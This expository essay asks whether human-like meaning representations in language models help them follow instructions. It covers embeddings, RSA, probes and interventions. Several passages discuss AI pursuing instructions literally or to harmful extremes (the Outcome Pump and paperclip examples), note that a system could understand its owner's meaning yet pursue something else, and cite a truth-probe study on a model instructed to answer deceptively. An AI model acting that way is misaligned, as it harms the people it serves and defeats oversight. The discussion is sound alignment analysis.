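# Human-like meaning representations in language models and their use for instruction following

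## The claim and the ideas behind it

A language model is a computer program that learns to predict text, and everyday chatbots and software assistants run on such models. A model represents words and sentences as long lists of numbers. Many studies compare these numbers with people's judgments of meaning, for instance by checking whether the numbers for "robin" are close to those for "sparrow" and far from those for "teapot". Building on this work, some claim that when a model's representations of meaning resemble people's, the model will more easily interpret an instruction as a sensible person would.

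Suppose someone shouts to a neighbour, "Get my grandmother out of the burning house." Taken literally, the instruction requires only that she end up outside, so the neighbour could satisfy it by throwing her from an upstairs window or carrying her body out after the fire. The speaker wants her out soon, alive and preferably not terrified, and would accept a broken front door but not harm to the child next door. The neighbour infers all this without noticing, though the sentence states none of it. The literal meaning of an instruction is what its words mean by themselves. Its intended meaning is what the speaker wants done, including the unstated conditions. Commonsense interpretation means recovering the intended meaning from the words, the context and ordinary knowledge of people and the world.

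The example adapts Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), a story about a mother trapped in a building and an imaginary device, the Outcome Pump, that makes a chosen outcome more probable. The device cannot take instructions in English, so its owner has to specify a measurable quantity and chooses the mother's distance from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her into the air. If the owner rules out explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Each added condition prevents one bad outcome but leaves others possible, because the owner's real wish depends on everything the owner cares about. In a note added in 2024, Yudkowsky insisted that the story is about how much a machine would have to *value* before anyone could safely give it a wish, not about what an AI could understand.

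### How text becomes numbers

Most readers can guess that the missing word in "Chris bit into the juicy ___ and placed it on the kitchen counter" is probably a fruit. Lake and Murphy (2020), in *Word meaning in minds and machines*, use this sentence to explain how a program can learn about words from text alone. "Plum" and "orange" both fit the gap, so a program that gets good at filling gaps has to treat the two alike. The idea that words have similar meanings if they occur in similar surroundings is called distributional semantics, and linguists had it by the 1950s.

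Latent Semantic Analysis, an early system based on word counts, grew out of research on document search, and in 1997 psychologists proposed it as a model of human knowledge. Their version split a collection of 4.6 million words into documents, recorded which words occurred in which documents, and compressed the resulting table until each word had a fairly short list of numbers. Such a list is called an embedding. An embedding represents an item as a vector, so that a program can compute distances and directions between items. Two words could end up close together without ever sharing a document if they appeared with similar words.

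Later systems predict instead of counting. In a method known as continuous bag-of-words, or CBOW, the program averages the embeddings of the words around a gap and compares that average with the embedding of every candidate word. In symbols, with $C$ for the surrounding words, $c_i$ for their embeddings and $w$ for the embedding of a candidate:

$$\bar{c}=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c_i\in C}c_i,\qquad P(w\mid C)=\frac{e^{\,w^{\top}\bar{c}}}{\sum_{w'}e^{\,w'^{\top}\bar{c}}}$$

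The product $w^{\top}\bar{c}$ is large when the two vectors point the same way, and the fraction turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training repeatedly adjusts all the embeddings to raise the probability of the word that was in the gap. Each adjustment moves that word's embedding towards the average embedding of the words around it. "Plum" and "orange" move towards similar averages, so they end up near each other even though the program was given no definition of fruit. In a CBOW model trained on 630 billion words of web text, Lake and Murphy found "luggage" and "backpack" among the nearest neighbours of "suitcase", and "parasol" and "raincoat" among those of "umbrella".

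Averaging ignores word order. "The angry dog bit a sleeping snake" and "A sleeping dog bit the angry snake" contain the same words, so their averages are identical. The same problem arises with instructions, where it matters who should carry whom, and out of what.

Language models deal with this by building up each word's representation in layers. Nearly all of them now use a design called the transformer. The model splits the text into words or pieces of words, looks up a starting embedding for each, and adds information about its position. The starting embedding for "bank" is the same whether the sentence is about rivers or money. In each layer, a mechanism called self-attention calculates how relevant the other words are to "bank" and mixes information from the relevant ones into its embedding. (Models that generate text, such as GPT-2, use only the preceding words.) The layer adds the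 result to the existing embedding, which therefore retains information about the original word. In "She swims toward the bank", the influence of "swims" should shift the embedding towards the river's edge. After the last layer, the model turns the final embedding into a probability for every possible next word.

The upper layers therefore represent the meanings of words in context, which are richer than dictionary definitions, and may also represent whole sentences and the situations they describe. Semantic structure is the pattern of similarities, categories and graded features that relates these meanings to one another.

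### From predicting text to following instructions

Training on prediction alone produces a base model. Lake and Murphy gave one, GPT-2, the words "Pick up the knife", and it continued, "If the blade is still on, place it in your pocket." That text could conceivably follow on some web page, but it is useless as a response to a request. GPT-2 had not been trained to treat those words as a request.

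Developers turn a base model into an assistant through instruction tuning, which means training it further on instructions paired with good responses. The model still predicts one piece of text after another, but it now learns to predict a good response to the instruction before it. Developers commonly then have people or other models compare several responses, and train the model to produce the preferred kind more often.

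Both stages build on the representations the base model has already learned, so the structure of those representations might matter for following instructions. If a base model already distinguishes rescuing a person from removing a body, a modest number of examples could be enough to teach it to respond to the difference. Otherwise, the examples also have to teach the distinction.

### The argument in five premises

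Written out in full, the claim is an argument with five premises:

1. Language models encode the meanings of words with a human-like semantic structure.
2. They do the same for sentences and for the situations that sentences describe.
3. They use what they encode, so that this structure affects what they produce.
4. Human-like structure, when a model uses it, makes commonsense interpretation easier to achieve.
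5. A model that interprets an instruction correctly will act accordingly.

Any of these premises can be false even if the others are true. Premise 2 would fail if a model placed "grandmother" near "grandfather" and "burning" near "smoke", as people do, but lost track of who is inside the house. Premise 3 is easy to overlook. It would fail if researchers found a pattern of numbers that reliably marks danger, but the model's answers didn't depend on that pattern.

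Premise 4, which matters most in practice, is that human-like structure makes a sensible reading easier to get, though it does not guarantee one. The best reason to believe it is that such structure should help a model apply a lesson from one case to others. In *Semantic Vector Spaces for Broadening Consideration of Consequences*, Summers Stay (2018) imagines a boy who hits a baseball through a window and hears his mother say "don't do that again". She could mean that he must never hit a ball with a bat, never play near the house, or never move his arms. The boy understands that throwing a stick indoors, near a lamp, counts as doing "that" because he groups situations much as his mother does. A learner that grouped them differently could obey her in the case of the window and still break the lamp. Similarly, a model with human-like categories should need fewer corrections, and each correction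 should cover the cases its author had in mind. This is an argument by analogy and needs direct tests.

Premises 1 to 4 concern understanding, so evidence for them cannot establish premise 5, which concerns motivation. *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly human breadth of ability) proposes building systems that do what their users mean, and it treats understanding and motivation separately. In this proposal, the system learns what people tend to mean through prediction or other kinds of learning, and making it pursue what it has understood is a separate engineering task.

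People who discuss AI risk often treat understanding an instruction and aiming to follow it as the same thing. In a well-known thought experiment, a powerful AI with the goal of maximising paper clips destroys everything else to make more of them. Its goal comes from the way its designers built and trained it. Some reply that a system built on word embeddings would understand "maximise" as people do, with the usual limits taken for granted. They may well be right about the word, but this does not settle the thought experiment, because a system could explain exactly what its owner meant and still pursue something else.

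Even so, the first four premises would matter a great deal if linguistic communication is necessary for robust value alignment, as LaCroix (2022) argues in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*. Robust value alignment means a dependable match between a system's objectives and human values. Linguistic communication may not be sufficient for it, so LaCroix's thesis leaves premise 5 open.

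### Where the claim comes from

People have wanted computers to act on what users mean for about as long as interactive computing has existed. In the mid-1960s, Warren Teitelman wrote DWIM ("Do What I Mean"), a package for the programming language Lisp that guessed what a user had meant to type and corrected the error. Critics complained that it suited only Teitelman's own typing mistakes. In Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* (2022), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls typing the command after an error on an old Lisp machine and finding that it worked surprisingly often. Mitchell treats it as a small version of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as their users or developers intend. DWIM only corrected slips, so it needed no representation of meaning.

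Handling anything beyond slips requires knowledge of what people want. Davey's (2017) interview with the researcher Long Ouyang, *How to Design AIs That Understand What Humans Want*, describes the computers of the time as "literalists". They could already write programs from examples, but the programs would fit what was literally true of the examples, regardless of what the person meant to convey.

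Summers Stay proposed word vectors as a source of the background knowledge that a system needs to follow commands. The chapter starts from the point that a command in ordinary language cannot state all its own limits, so the system has to know the rest already. Engineers had tried for decades to write such knowledge down by hand, in databases of logical statements, but the results were brittle. For example, a database might record that gasoline causes a fire hazard, but return nothing when asked what gasoline has a tendency to do, unless someone has also written rules that connect the two phrasings.

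Vectors tolerate loose matches and also support a crude sort of reasoning by arithmetic. To complete "A is to B as C is to D", a program computes B + C − A and looks for the nearest word. "Seat belt" occurs in text about roads and safety, and "life preserver" in text about the sea and safety, so completing "seat belt is to car as life preserver is to" should give "boat" or "ship". Summers Stay also sketches how a system might foresee an accident in this way. One vector leads from a finger to the cutting board it rests on, and another leads from the board to the knife that people use there. Their sum links the finger to the knife, which indicates that the knife could affect the finger. The sketch uses vectors built by hand for the purpose, so it shows that vectors could hold such knowledge but not that learning from text would put it there.

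The chapter reports failures on that question. The neighbours of "safe" include "secure" and "protected", but also "unsafe", "dangerous" and "hazardous", because people use all these words in the same discussions. Confusing these meanings would be dangerous when planning a rescue from a fire. Colour was largely missing too, because newspapers seldom mention facts such as strawberries being red. Given "blueberry is to blue jay as strawberry is to what?", a standard set of vectors returned mostly birds but did not favour red ones. Summers Stay expected a system to learn most of what it must know about the consequences of its actions by acting in a safe practice environment, not from text or still images. The vectors in these examples each represented an isolated word. The layered models described above do far more with context, but the worry about what text leaves out applies to them as well.

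A bolder proposal came up in a 2019 discussion among alignment researchers. It would train one system on both text and sensory data until descriptions and states of the world shared a single internal space. Operators could then enter a phrase such as "human values satisfied" and have the system choose actions that moved the world towards the matching region of that space. The proposal was written as a post-mortem, and its author saw serious problems with it. A system that searches hard for states matching a phrase will tend to find the odd cases where the match breaks down, so a concept that describes the world well may fail as a target. The author also doubted that skill at reading everyday wishes, such as working out what to do about a friend who wants to go to the gym, would extend to interpreting people in the way they would want.

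A reply written for a research newsletter argued that machine learning would probably supply common sense in one way or another, so there was little need to look for a special method. The hard part was getting a system to use that common sense to interpret its instructions correctly, and this might be as simple as giving them in natural language. The reply added that part of understanding what people mean is not pursuing an instruction literally to extremes. This treats premise 5 as if it followed from premise 4, but a system could recognise that a speaker would object to an extreme reading and still act on it.

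Lake and Murphy approached the subject from psychology. Lake works on machine learning as well as human cognition, and Murphy on concepts. They asked what a theory of word meaning has to explain, and arrived at five tests, which a family dinner can illustrate. Someone describes a scene by saying "That knife is dirty". Someone else responds appropriately to the implied instruction by fetching a clean one. The first speaker wanted a particular kind of knife, and chooses words to fit that goal by saying "I was hoping for a butter knife". The listener has to combine "butter" and "knife" into the idea of a short, blunt knife for butter, not a knife made of butter. When a parent says that forks go on the left, the children may change their beliefs about tables in general.

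Their third test is responding to instructions, which they argue requires a listener to represent the speaker's goal and connect it to the physical world. The text-only models they examined could respond to an instruction only by generating more text, so they turned to other researchers' experiments with simulated agents that receive written commands and move around in small artificial worlds. In a flat grid, agents practised the word "not" with 20 kinds of object. When a command like "find not the ball" named an object they had not practised it with, they chose correctly less than half the time. In a richer three-dimensional world, agents chose correctly between 60% and 80% of the time. Agents that had learned to walk to targets in every direction except the southwest never reached a target placed there.

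Those agents learned their vocabulary from the training tasks rather than from a large body of text, so their failures are weak evidence about today's models. The failures do show how a system follows instructions when words have no meaning for it beyond the situations in which it practised them. Lake and Murphy also mention early attempts to build such agents on a pretrained language model. This helped with synonyms and more natural phrasing, as premise 4 would predict, though they judged the gains modest compared with people's flexibility. Overall, they concluded that the models of 2020 captured word similarity fairly well but were too weakly tied to the desires, goals and beliefs that people express through words.

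Two years later, Mitchell still described humanlike concepts as the most important open problem in AI and an essential first step towards teaching machines ethical concepts. A more recent essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, starts from nearly the opposite position. Developers first train their models on a vast amount of human writing, which plausibly gives the models many human-like representations early on, including representations of what people mean by "helpfulness" and "honesty".

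## How resemblance to human meaning is measured

Calling a language model "human-like" can mean at least four things. The model may give the same answers as people to questions about meaning. It may arrange meanings in the same pattern as people do, which researchers call having the same geometry. Its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, may contain the same information, so that a researcher could tell from them whether a sentence describes something dangerous. Or the model may use that information to produce its answers.

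A model can have one of these without the others. For example, it could answer every question about fire correctly but group fires, floods and candles in a way no person would. Premises 1 and 2 are mostly about geometry, and the usual evidence for them is questionnaires and comparisons of distances. Premise 3 is about use, and only experiments that change a running model test it directly.

### Giving people and models the same task

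Psychologists have long collected rating norms, which are average answers to questions such as "How similar are these two things?" Researchers can ask a model the same questions. In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) had ten people rate all 435 pairs of 30 tools and reptiles on a seven-point scale, then had GPT-3 rate the same pairs. Ratings have two drawbacks. People who see the same similarities may use the scale differently, so one person's 5 is another's 3. The number of pairs also grows quickly with the number of objects, and 1,854 objects make about 1.7 million pairs.

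The triplet task measures similarity without a rating scale. Participants see three items and choose the odd one out, or decide which of two items is more like a third. *Taste Metaphors Ground Emotion Concepts Through the Shared Attribute of Valence* gives the example of "green", "blue" and "sour". Most people would drop "sour", which shows that they find green and blue the most similar pair. With "green", "envy" and "unripe" the choice is much harder, because green goes with either of the others. A single choice carries little information, but thousands of them together determine where each item lies relative to the rest.

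The best-known materials for this task come from THINGS, a set of 1,854 everyday objects such as lions, banjos and cars. Asking about every possible triplet would take 1.06 billion judgments. Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023), in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets*, report that 1.46 million judgments were enough to predict people's other choices nearly as well as possible, given how inconsistent people's answers are. The collection has since grown to 4.7 million judgments from 12,340 people.

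To turn the choices into an embedding, a program gives each object a list of numbers, none of them negative, and measures the similarity of two objects by the product of their lists. If $x_i$, $x_j$ and $x_k$ are the lists for three objects, the predicted probability that people will pair $i$ with $j$ and leave out $k$ is

$$P(i,j\mid i,j,k)=\frac{e^{\,x_i^{\top}x_j}}{e^{\,x_i^{\top}x_j}+e^{\,x_i^{\top}x_k}+e^{\,x_j^{\top}x_k}}$$

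The program adjusts the numbers in the lists to make the choices people made as probable as possible. A penalty on large numbers also pushes most values to zero. Each remaining dimension therefore applies to only some objects, and researchers can often give it a name, such as "colourful" or "animal-related", that roughly fits.

Researchers can give language models the same test in writing. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, chose 128 of the THINGS objects and asked each of 77 models about 35,000 questions of the form "Which item is most similar to X: Y or Z?" They fitted an embedding to each model's answers so that they could compare it with the human embedding.

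### Comparing two geometries

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two embeddings by the distances between words in each. Researchers can't compare the embeddings number by number, because a model may use thousands of numbers for each word and the human embedding a few dozen, and the twelfth number in one has no counterpart in the other. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, point out that researchers using RSA don't need to match up the parts of two systems, which is why it works for brains as well as computer programs.

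The procedure has two steps. A researcher first makes a table for each system, with the same items along the top and down the side and the distance between two items in each cell. Nili and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe the basic version, in which the table is symmetric and has zeros on the diagonal. The researcher then takes the cells on one side of the diagonal, one for each pair of items, and calculates how well the two tables agree. A common choice is the Spearman rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the distances. With $n$ pairs, no ties, and $d$ for the difference between a pair's two ranks, it is

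$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order.

Suppose the items are a dog, a cat, a car and a bus. They make six pairs, and the table below gives each pair an invented rank from 1 (closest) to 6 (furthest apart).

| Pair | People | Language model | Categories only |
|---|---|---|---|
| car–bus | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| dog–cat | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
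| cat–bus | 3 | 4 | 4.5 |
| cat–car | 4 | 3 | 4.5 |
| dog–car | 5 | 6 | 4.5 |
| dog–bus | 6 | 5 | 4.5 |

The language model's ranks differ from people's by one place in four rows, so the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/210, or 0.89. The much cruder system in the last column scores almost as high, at about 0.83, although it records only whether something is an animal or a vehicle. It ties the two same-category pairs for closest and the four mixed pairs for furthest. The short formula doesn't apply when there are ties, so this score is the ordinary correlation between the system's ranks and people's.

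Nearly all of the model's score could therefore come from the simple distinction between animals and vehicles. Even a system that made this distinction but put every pair within those two groups in the wrong order would score 0.37. The four mixed pairs show how much the language model adds. On those alone, its correlation with human judgments is 0.6, while a system that only separates animals from vehicles makes no prediction.

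Using Kendall's tau-a instead helps a little. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014), in *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, recommend it when one of the systems being compared predicts ties. Tau-a is the number of pairs of rows that both columns put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Tied pairs count only toward the total. With tau-a, the language model scores 0.73 and the crude system 0.53, so the gap between them grows from 0.06 to 0.20.

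In the one field where both have been measured, the choice of items matters more than the choice of statistic. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026) compared 27 representations of speech using vowels, because phoneticians can measure from a recording where each vowel lies relative to the others, which gives a correct arrangement to check against. RSA and two rival measures ranked the 27 in much the same order overall, though they agreed less about the trained models. Changing the vowels made a bigger difference. If two analysts each compared five vowel categories drawn at random, their estimates of the trained models' advantage over simple acoustic measurements would differ by 0.146 on average, although the advantage itself was only about 0.055.

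They also found the effect of coarse categories that the toy example illustrates. When they merged 28 English vowel categories into 12, the six weakest representations gained 0.12 on average and the six strongest gained 0.03. The underlying problem probably affects word meanings too, although the effects may differ in size. It is harder to detect there because nobody has an independent measurement of where "knife" should lie in relation to "danger".

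One way to compare two accounts of meaning is to test them on items where they disagree. *AI‐Enhanced Semantic Feature Norms for 786 Concepts* compares two sets of data about what objects are like, one collected from people alone and the other extended with a language model. In the extended set, "accordion" was closer to "flute" than to "geyser", while in the people-only set it was closer to "geyser". The researchers built 1,424 triplets of this kind and asked 31 people to judge them. Random triplets would mostly have been easy cases on which both sets agreed.

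The main alternative to RSA is the Procrustes fit, which compares positions directly. Imagine two maps of the same towns, drawn at different scales and turned different ways. A Procrustes fit slides, rotates and resizes one map until its towns lie as close as possible to the same towns on the other, but it may not bend or tear the paper. Studdiford and colleagues then calculate

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\text{residual error}}{\text{human variance}}$$

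The residual error is the sum of the squared distances that remain between matching points. The human variance is the sum of the squared distances from each human point to the centre of the human map. An $R^2$ of 1 means that the maps coincide, and 0 means that the model's map predicts the human positions no better than placing every object at the centre of the human map. In the study's data, the Procrustes scores closely tracked those from RSA.

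Coarse categories can inflate this measure too. If the widest gap on the human map is between living things and tools, a model can account for most of the variance by reproducing that gap. Suresh and colleagues used 30 objects, half tools and half reptiles, and people's triplet choices and ratings separated the two groups sharply but showed little structure within either. Because a model can easily score high on such a set, a low score is more informative than a high one.

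A model can also match people's average ratings for a type of sentence but differ from them in which of those sentences it treats as similar. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2026) compares people's and models' ratings of 240 sentences on 40 questions such as "Is this sarcastic?" It correlates the average ratings for each type of sentence and also compares the distances between individual sentences. For sarcastic sentences, a small Llama model's average ratings correlated reliably with people's, but under the plainer of two prompts, its distances showed almost no correlation with theirs (0.007).

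Conversely, a difference in geometry need not affect behaviour. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) analysed simplified networks mathematically and found that networks computing exactly the same function can have very different distances between their internal representations. RSA scores reflect what these networks do only when constraints allow just one geometry for each function. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a language model will treat instructions differently from a person.

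### The human ceiling

People don't agree perfectly with one another, so no model can agree perfectly with all of them. Researchers call this limit the human ceiling, or noise ceiling. In the triplet task that Suresh and colleagues ran, people agreed with each other about 75% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A model that matched people's choices on 75% of the triplets would be as close to them as they are to each other.

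For tables of distances, the ceiling is usually a range. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*, a study of brain recordings, explains how to calculate it. Correlating each person's table with the average table of everyone else gives the lower bound. Including the person in the average gives the upper bound, which is slightly too high because each person's data is then on both sides of the comparison. A model that scores inside the range does about as well as the data can show.

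The ceiling measures only consistency. Khaous and Wisniewski split their vowel recordings in half and found that the two halves gave almost identical arrangements, with a typical reliability of 0.997. They warn that this would not reveal a systematic error, since software that consistently misread a vowel would produce the same wrong answer in both halves. Word judgments have the same weakness. If everyone in a study took "bat" to mean the animal, they would agree closely, and a model that took it to mean the sports equipment would look less human than it is.

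### Asking a model and reading its activations

Researchers can measure the geometry of a model's representations by collecting its judgments or by reading activations directly from its layers. Studdiford and colleagues collected judgments because there is no general method for finding which part of a model holds knowledge comparable to a person's, and the right part may differ between model families. They also thought it fairer to give people and models similar tests than to compare people's choices with a model's internal states.

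The drawback is that a model's answers depend on how well it can follow the test format. A base model may continue the text instead of answering it as a question, as GPT-2 did with "Pick up the knife". Its answers could then differ from people's even if its representations were similar to theirs. Studdiford and colleagues added the word "Answer:" to the prompts for base models, which probably helps, but a low score could still be due to the format.

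Suresh and colleagues found that the wording of the task could change the apparent geometry a great deal. They estimated the similarities among their 30 objects from feature lists, triplet choices and direct ratings. For people, the three estimates agreed well, with squared Procrustes correlations of 0.96, 0.84 and 0.72, even though the feature lists came from Dutch-speaking Belgian students and the other data from Americans two decades later. GPT-3's ratings accounted for less than half of the variance in its own feature lists and triplet choices. The researchers suggested that people draw on a stable core of concepts in every task, while a transformer computes each word's representation afresh from the surrounding text. Later models may be more consistent than GPT-3, but the result is a good reason not to rely on a single task.

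*From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison between models' answers and their activations. The researchers tested eight instruction-tuned models on 5,000 common English nouns, in more than 17.5 million trials. In the forced-choice task, a model saw one noun and 16 others and picked the two most closely related to it. In free association, it saw a noun and produced five words of its own. Two nouns counted as similar if the model gave similar responses to them. The researchers then used RSA to compare these similarities with those between the nouns' activations in the same model's layers.

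The average correlation was 0.43 for forced choice and 0.18 for free association. Free association scored lower partly because its responses vary so much that two nouns may share hardly any, which leaves little to compare. The average similarities between nouns in the seven other models' activations were a much better predictor of those in the model under test, with a correlation of 0.74.

The geometry of the activations also varied with the layer and the context. The researchers took each noun's representation from four contexts, including the question "What is the meaning of the word?" and an average over 50 ordinary sentences from the web. With the question, the activations best matched the forced choices about 30% of the way through the layers. With the average over sentences, the best match came at about 72%, and the match was weaker overall. A description of a model's geometry is therefore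 incomplete unless it specifies the layer, the context and the task. A single layer's activations can contain information that the model's answer doesn't express, and they don't show the further computation that the answer depends on.

### Why a successful probe is not enough

A distance between two representations combines all their differences into one number. To look for a single property, such as whether a sentence describes a danger, researchers train a probe. They run many labelled sentences through the model, record the activations, and train a small classifier to predict the labels from them. The simplest probe, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. If the probe also predicts the labels of new sentences, the property is decodable, meaning that the activations contain enough information to recover it.

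But the probe is itself trained, so it may have learned the task instead of finding the answer in the model. A large enough probe with enough examples can learn almost anything from representations that only identify the words. A "danger" probe might memorise that "knife" and "fire" go with one label and "pillow" with the other.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a test of how much a probe can memorise. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to identify parts of speech such as nouns and verbs. They then set a control task that gave each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 possible labels at random. A word kept its label wherever it appeared, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. A probe could get these labels right only by memorising them word by word. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on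 the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% on real parts of speech but also 92.8% on the random labels, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task but only 71.2% on the random labels, for a selectivity of 26 points. The linear probe's success is therefore much better evidence about ELMo. Selectivity could even reverse a conclusion about which layer best represents parts of speech, because linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26).

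Later work questioned whether control tasks always measure the right thing. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that extracts properties by prompting the model, which scored 74.5% on random labels. This made it the least selective method in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's standard, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The standard assumes that success with random labels can come only from the probe, which may be false. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the amount of information needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the representations. The message is short if the property is easy to extract and longer if the probe has to memorise, even when accuracy is the same.

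Correlated properties also make probe results hard to interpret. Sentences about danger are often also about accidents, weapons or hospitals, and a probe for danger may pick up on any of these instead. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) tries to separate what each property contributes by working in the opposite direction, from known properties to the model's activations. The method is still observational, as the paper acknowledges, and cannot show how the model uses any of these properties.

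Even a better probe cannot show whether a model uses the information the probe finds. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) treats a probe's result as an upper bound on the relevant information a model could use. The model may use none of it, because some of the regularities it learns from text may remain in its activations without affecting the next word. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying models' internal workings, still classes decodability as coarse, correlational evidence.

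### Changing the representation

To test whether a model uses a property, researchers alter the model's representation of that property partway through a run, compute the remaining layers, and check whether the output changes as predicted.

Grammatical number offers a clear test of whether a model uses the information it encodes. In "The boy with the keys ___ the door", the verb should be "locks", because the subject is "boy", not "keys". Canby, Davies and colleagues used sentences like this in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) to test BERT, an early transformer that fills gaps in text. They trained a probe to read the subject's number from BERT's activations, then used the probe to change the activations so that they encoded a plural subject. If BERT then gives "lock" a higher probability than "locks", it must have been using the information about number.

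That conclusion holds only if the change removed every trace of the singular subject and left everything else alone, including the number of "keys". Canby and colleagues checked both with separate probes and combined the two scores in a harmonic mean, which is low whenever either score is low. A change that did nothing would leave every other property intact but would not remove the singular subject, so its combined score would be zero.

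None of the intervention methods tested was reliable in every layer, and more complete changes tended to do more damage to other properties. Replacing one value with another, such as singular with plural, worked much better than trying to delete the information. The more reliable interventions also had larger effects on BERT's choice of verb. An intervention may therefore have no effect either because the model doesn't use the property or because the intervention was poor. These experiments covered only two properties with two values each, and "dangerous" is a far less clear-cut property than "plural".

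An intervention can also show that a probe partly reads features other than those that most affect the model's output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe for truth in a version of Google's Gemma 2 model, which they had instructed to answer factual questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations down into thousands of simpler features. They ranked these features by how closely they matched the direction the probe reads, and again by how strongly they affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

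They then removed features and counted how many answers changed. Removing features that were high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the answers. Removing an equal number that were high only on the probe's list flipped about 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The two top-100 lists shared more features than the fewer than one expected by chance, so the probe had found something real. But most of the features that best matched its direction had little effect on the model's answers. This was a small study of one probe in one model, and the percentages may well differ elsewhere.

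The comparisons of geometry described above are all correlational, so they cannot show whether human-like geometry affects a model's behaviour. Schiekiera and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own results, and suggest altering particular activations to see whether a model's similarity judgments shift in the predicted way. The same approach would work for instructions. A researcher could take a model that is planning how to get the grandmother out of the burning house, change its activations to encode her as already standing in the street, and check whether the rescue disappears from the plan while the call to the fire brigade remains.

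## Word meanings: where models and people agree and differ

Premise 1 is that language models encode word meanings with a human-like structure. That structure includes categories (a robin is a bird, a hammer is a tool), graded features (an alligator is more dangerous than a dolphin) and typicality (a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin). The evidence supports the premise fairly well for categories and graded features. For typicality, the largest study found hardly any match between models and people, probably in part because of how it measured typicality.

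Most of this evidence comes from models with publicly available weights, such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Outside researchers can query the most capable commercial models but cannot read their activations.

### Placing words on a scale

The distance between two embeddings measures only overall similarity, whereas people can compare the same two things in many respects. Dolphins and alligators are similar in size, somewhat different in intelligence and very different in danger. Grand, Blank and colleagues (2018), in *Semantic projection*, showed how to recover these separate comparisons from ordinary word embeddings. To compare animals by size, they drew a line through the embedding space from "small" to "large" and looked at where each animal fell along it. Three words stood for each end, so that the result depended less on any one of them:

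$$\text{size}(\text{horse})=v_{\text{horse}}\cdot\left(\bar v_{\text{large, big, huge}}-\bar v_{\text{small, little, tiny}}\right)$$

Here $v_{\text{horse}}$ is the embedding of "horse", and each $\bar v$ is the average of three embeddings. A larger product puts the horse nearer the large end. Horses and tigers are close together on this line because they are similar in size, even though their full embeddings may be further apart.

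The researchers used GloVe embeddings to test 52 combinations of a category and a feature, such as animals by danger and cities by cost. For each combination, 25 people rated every item on a sliding scale. The median correlation between the projections and people's average ratings was 0.47, while one person's ratings typically correlated at 0.76 with the average of everyone else's. The method did best on first names by gender (0.94) and failed on cities by cost (−0.15) and professions by location (−0.12). It recovered danger, which matters a good deal for instructions, in every category where the researchers tested it.

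Subtracting one end of the scale from the other was essential. With only the "large" words and their counterparts on other scales, the median correlation fell to 0.18, and with only the "small" end it fell to zero. The embedding of "large" reflects much besides size, and subtracting "small" removes much of what the two words share. Subtraction also eases the problem that Summers Stay had with "safe" and "dangerous", because two words can lie close together and still define a usable line.

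GloVe has a single embedding for each spelling, so the bat that flies and the bat that hits a ball share one. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, avoided this by starting from definitions. They gave base models examples of a description followed by the matching word, then a new description such as "Earth's natural satellite". The model had to supply "moon", and the researchers took its activations at that point as its representation of the concept. With 24 examples, Llama 3 70B produced the exact word for 89% of the test objects, which came from the THINGS set.

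The model did more than copy from its examples. In one variant, the researchers included the description they were going to test among the examples, but paired it with a random word or letter. When this was the only example, the model repeated the wrong label. As they added correct examples for other objects, it increasingly gave the right word instead.

These representations predicted people's ratings on the same 52 combinations far better than GloVe had. The median correlation was 0.82, and 48 of the 52 were above 0.5. Xu and colleagues used rank correlations and Grand and colleagues used ordinary ones, but the newer representations also did better on most combinations when both were scored the same way. They also captured categories. Assigning each object to the category with the most similar prototype gave the right answer 91% of the time with these representations, compared with 78%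 with FastText, an older set of word embeddings.

Some of the improvement could come from the definitions themselves, which often name the category and may mention size or speed. Similarity is a harder test, because a definition of one thing, such as a banjo, is unlikely to compare it with another, such as a lion. On the THINGS triplets, the odd one out computed from the representations matched people's choice 52% of the time. Guessing would give 33%, and the human ceiling was about 68%. Llama did worst where people had relied on colour or texture.

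Xu and colleagues also compared dozens of models with one another. The more closely a model's arrangement of concepts resembled that of Llama 3 70B, the better the model did on general tests of understanding and reasoning, with a correlation of 0.83. Large models trained on plenty of text could resemble one another and score well for many reasons, so this correlation does not establish that a good conceptual structure makes a model more capable. The comparison was also with another model rather than with people.

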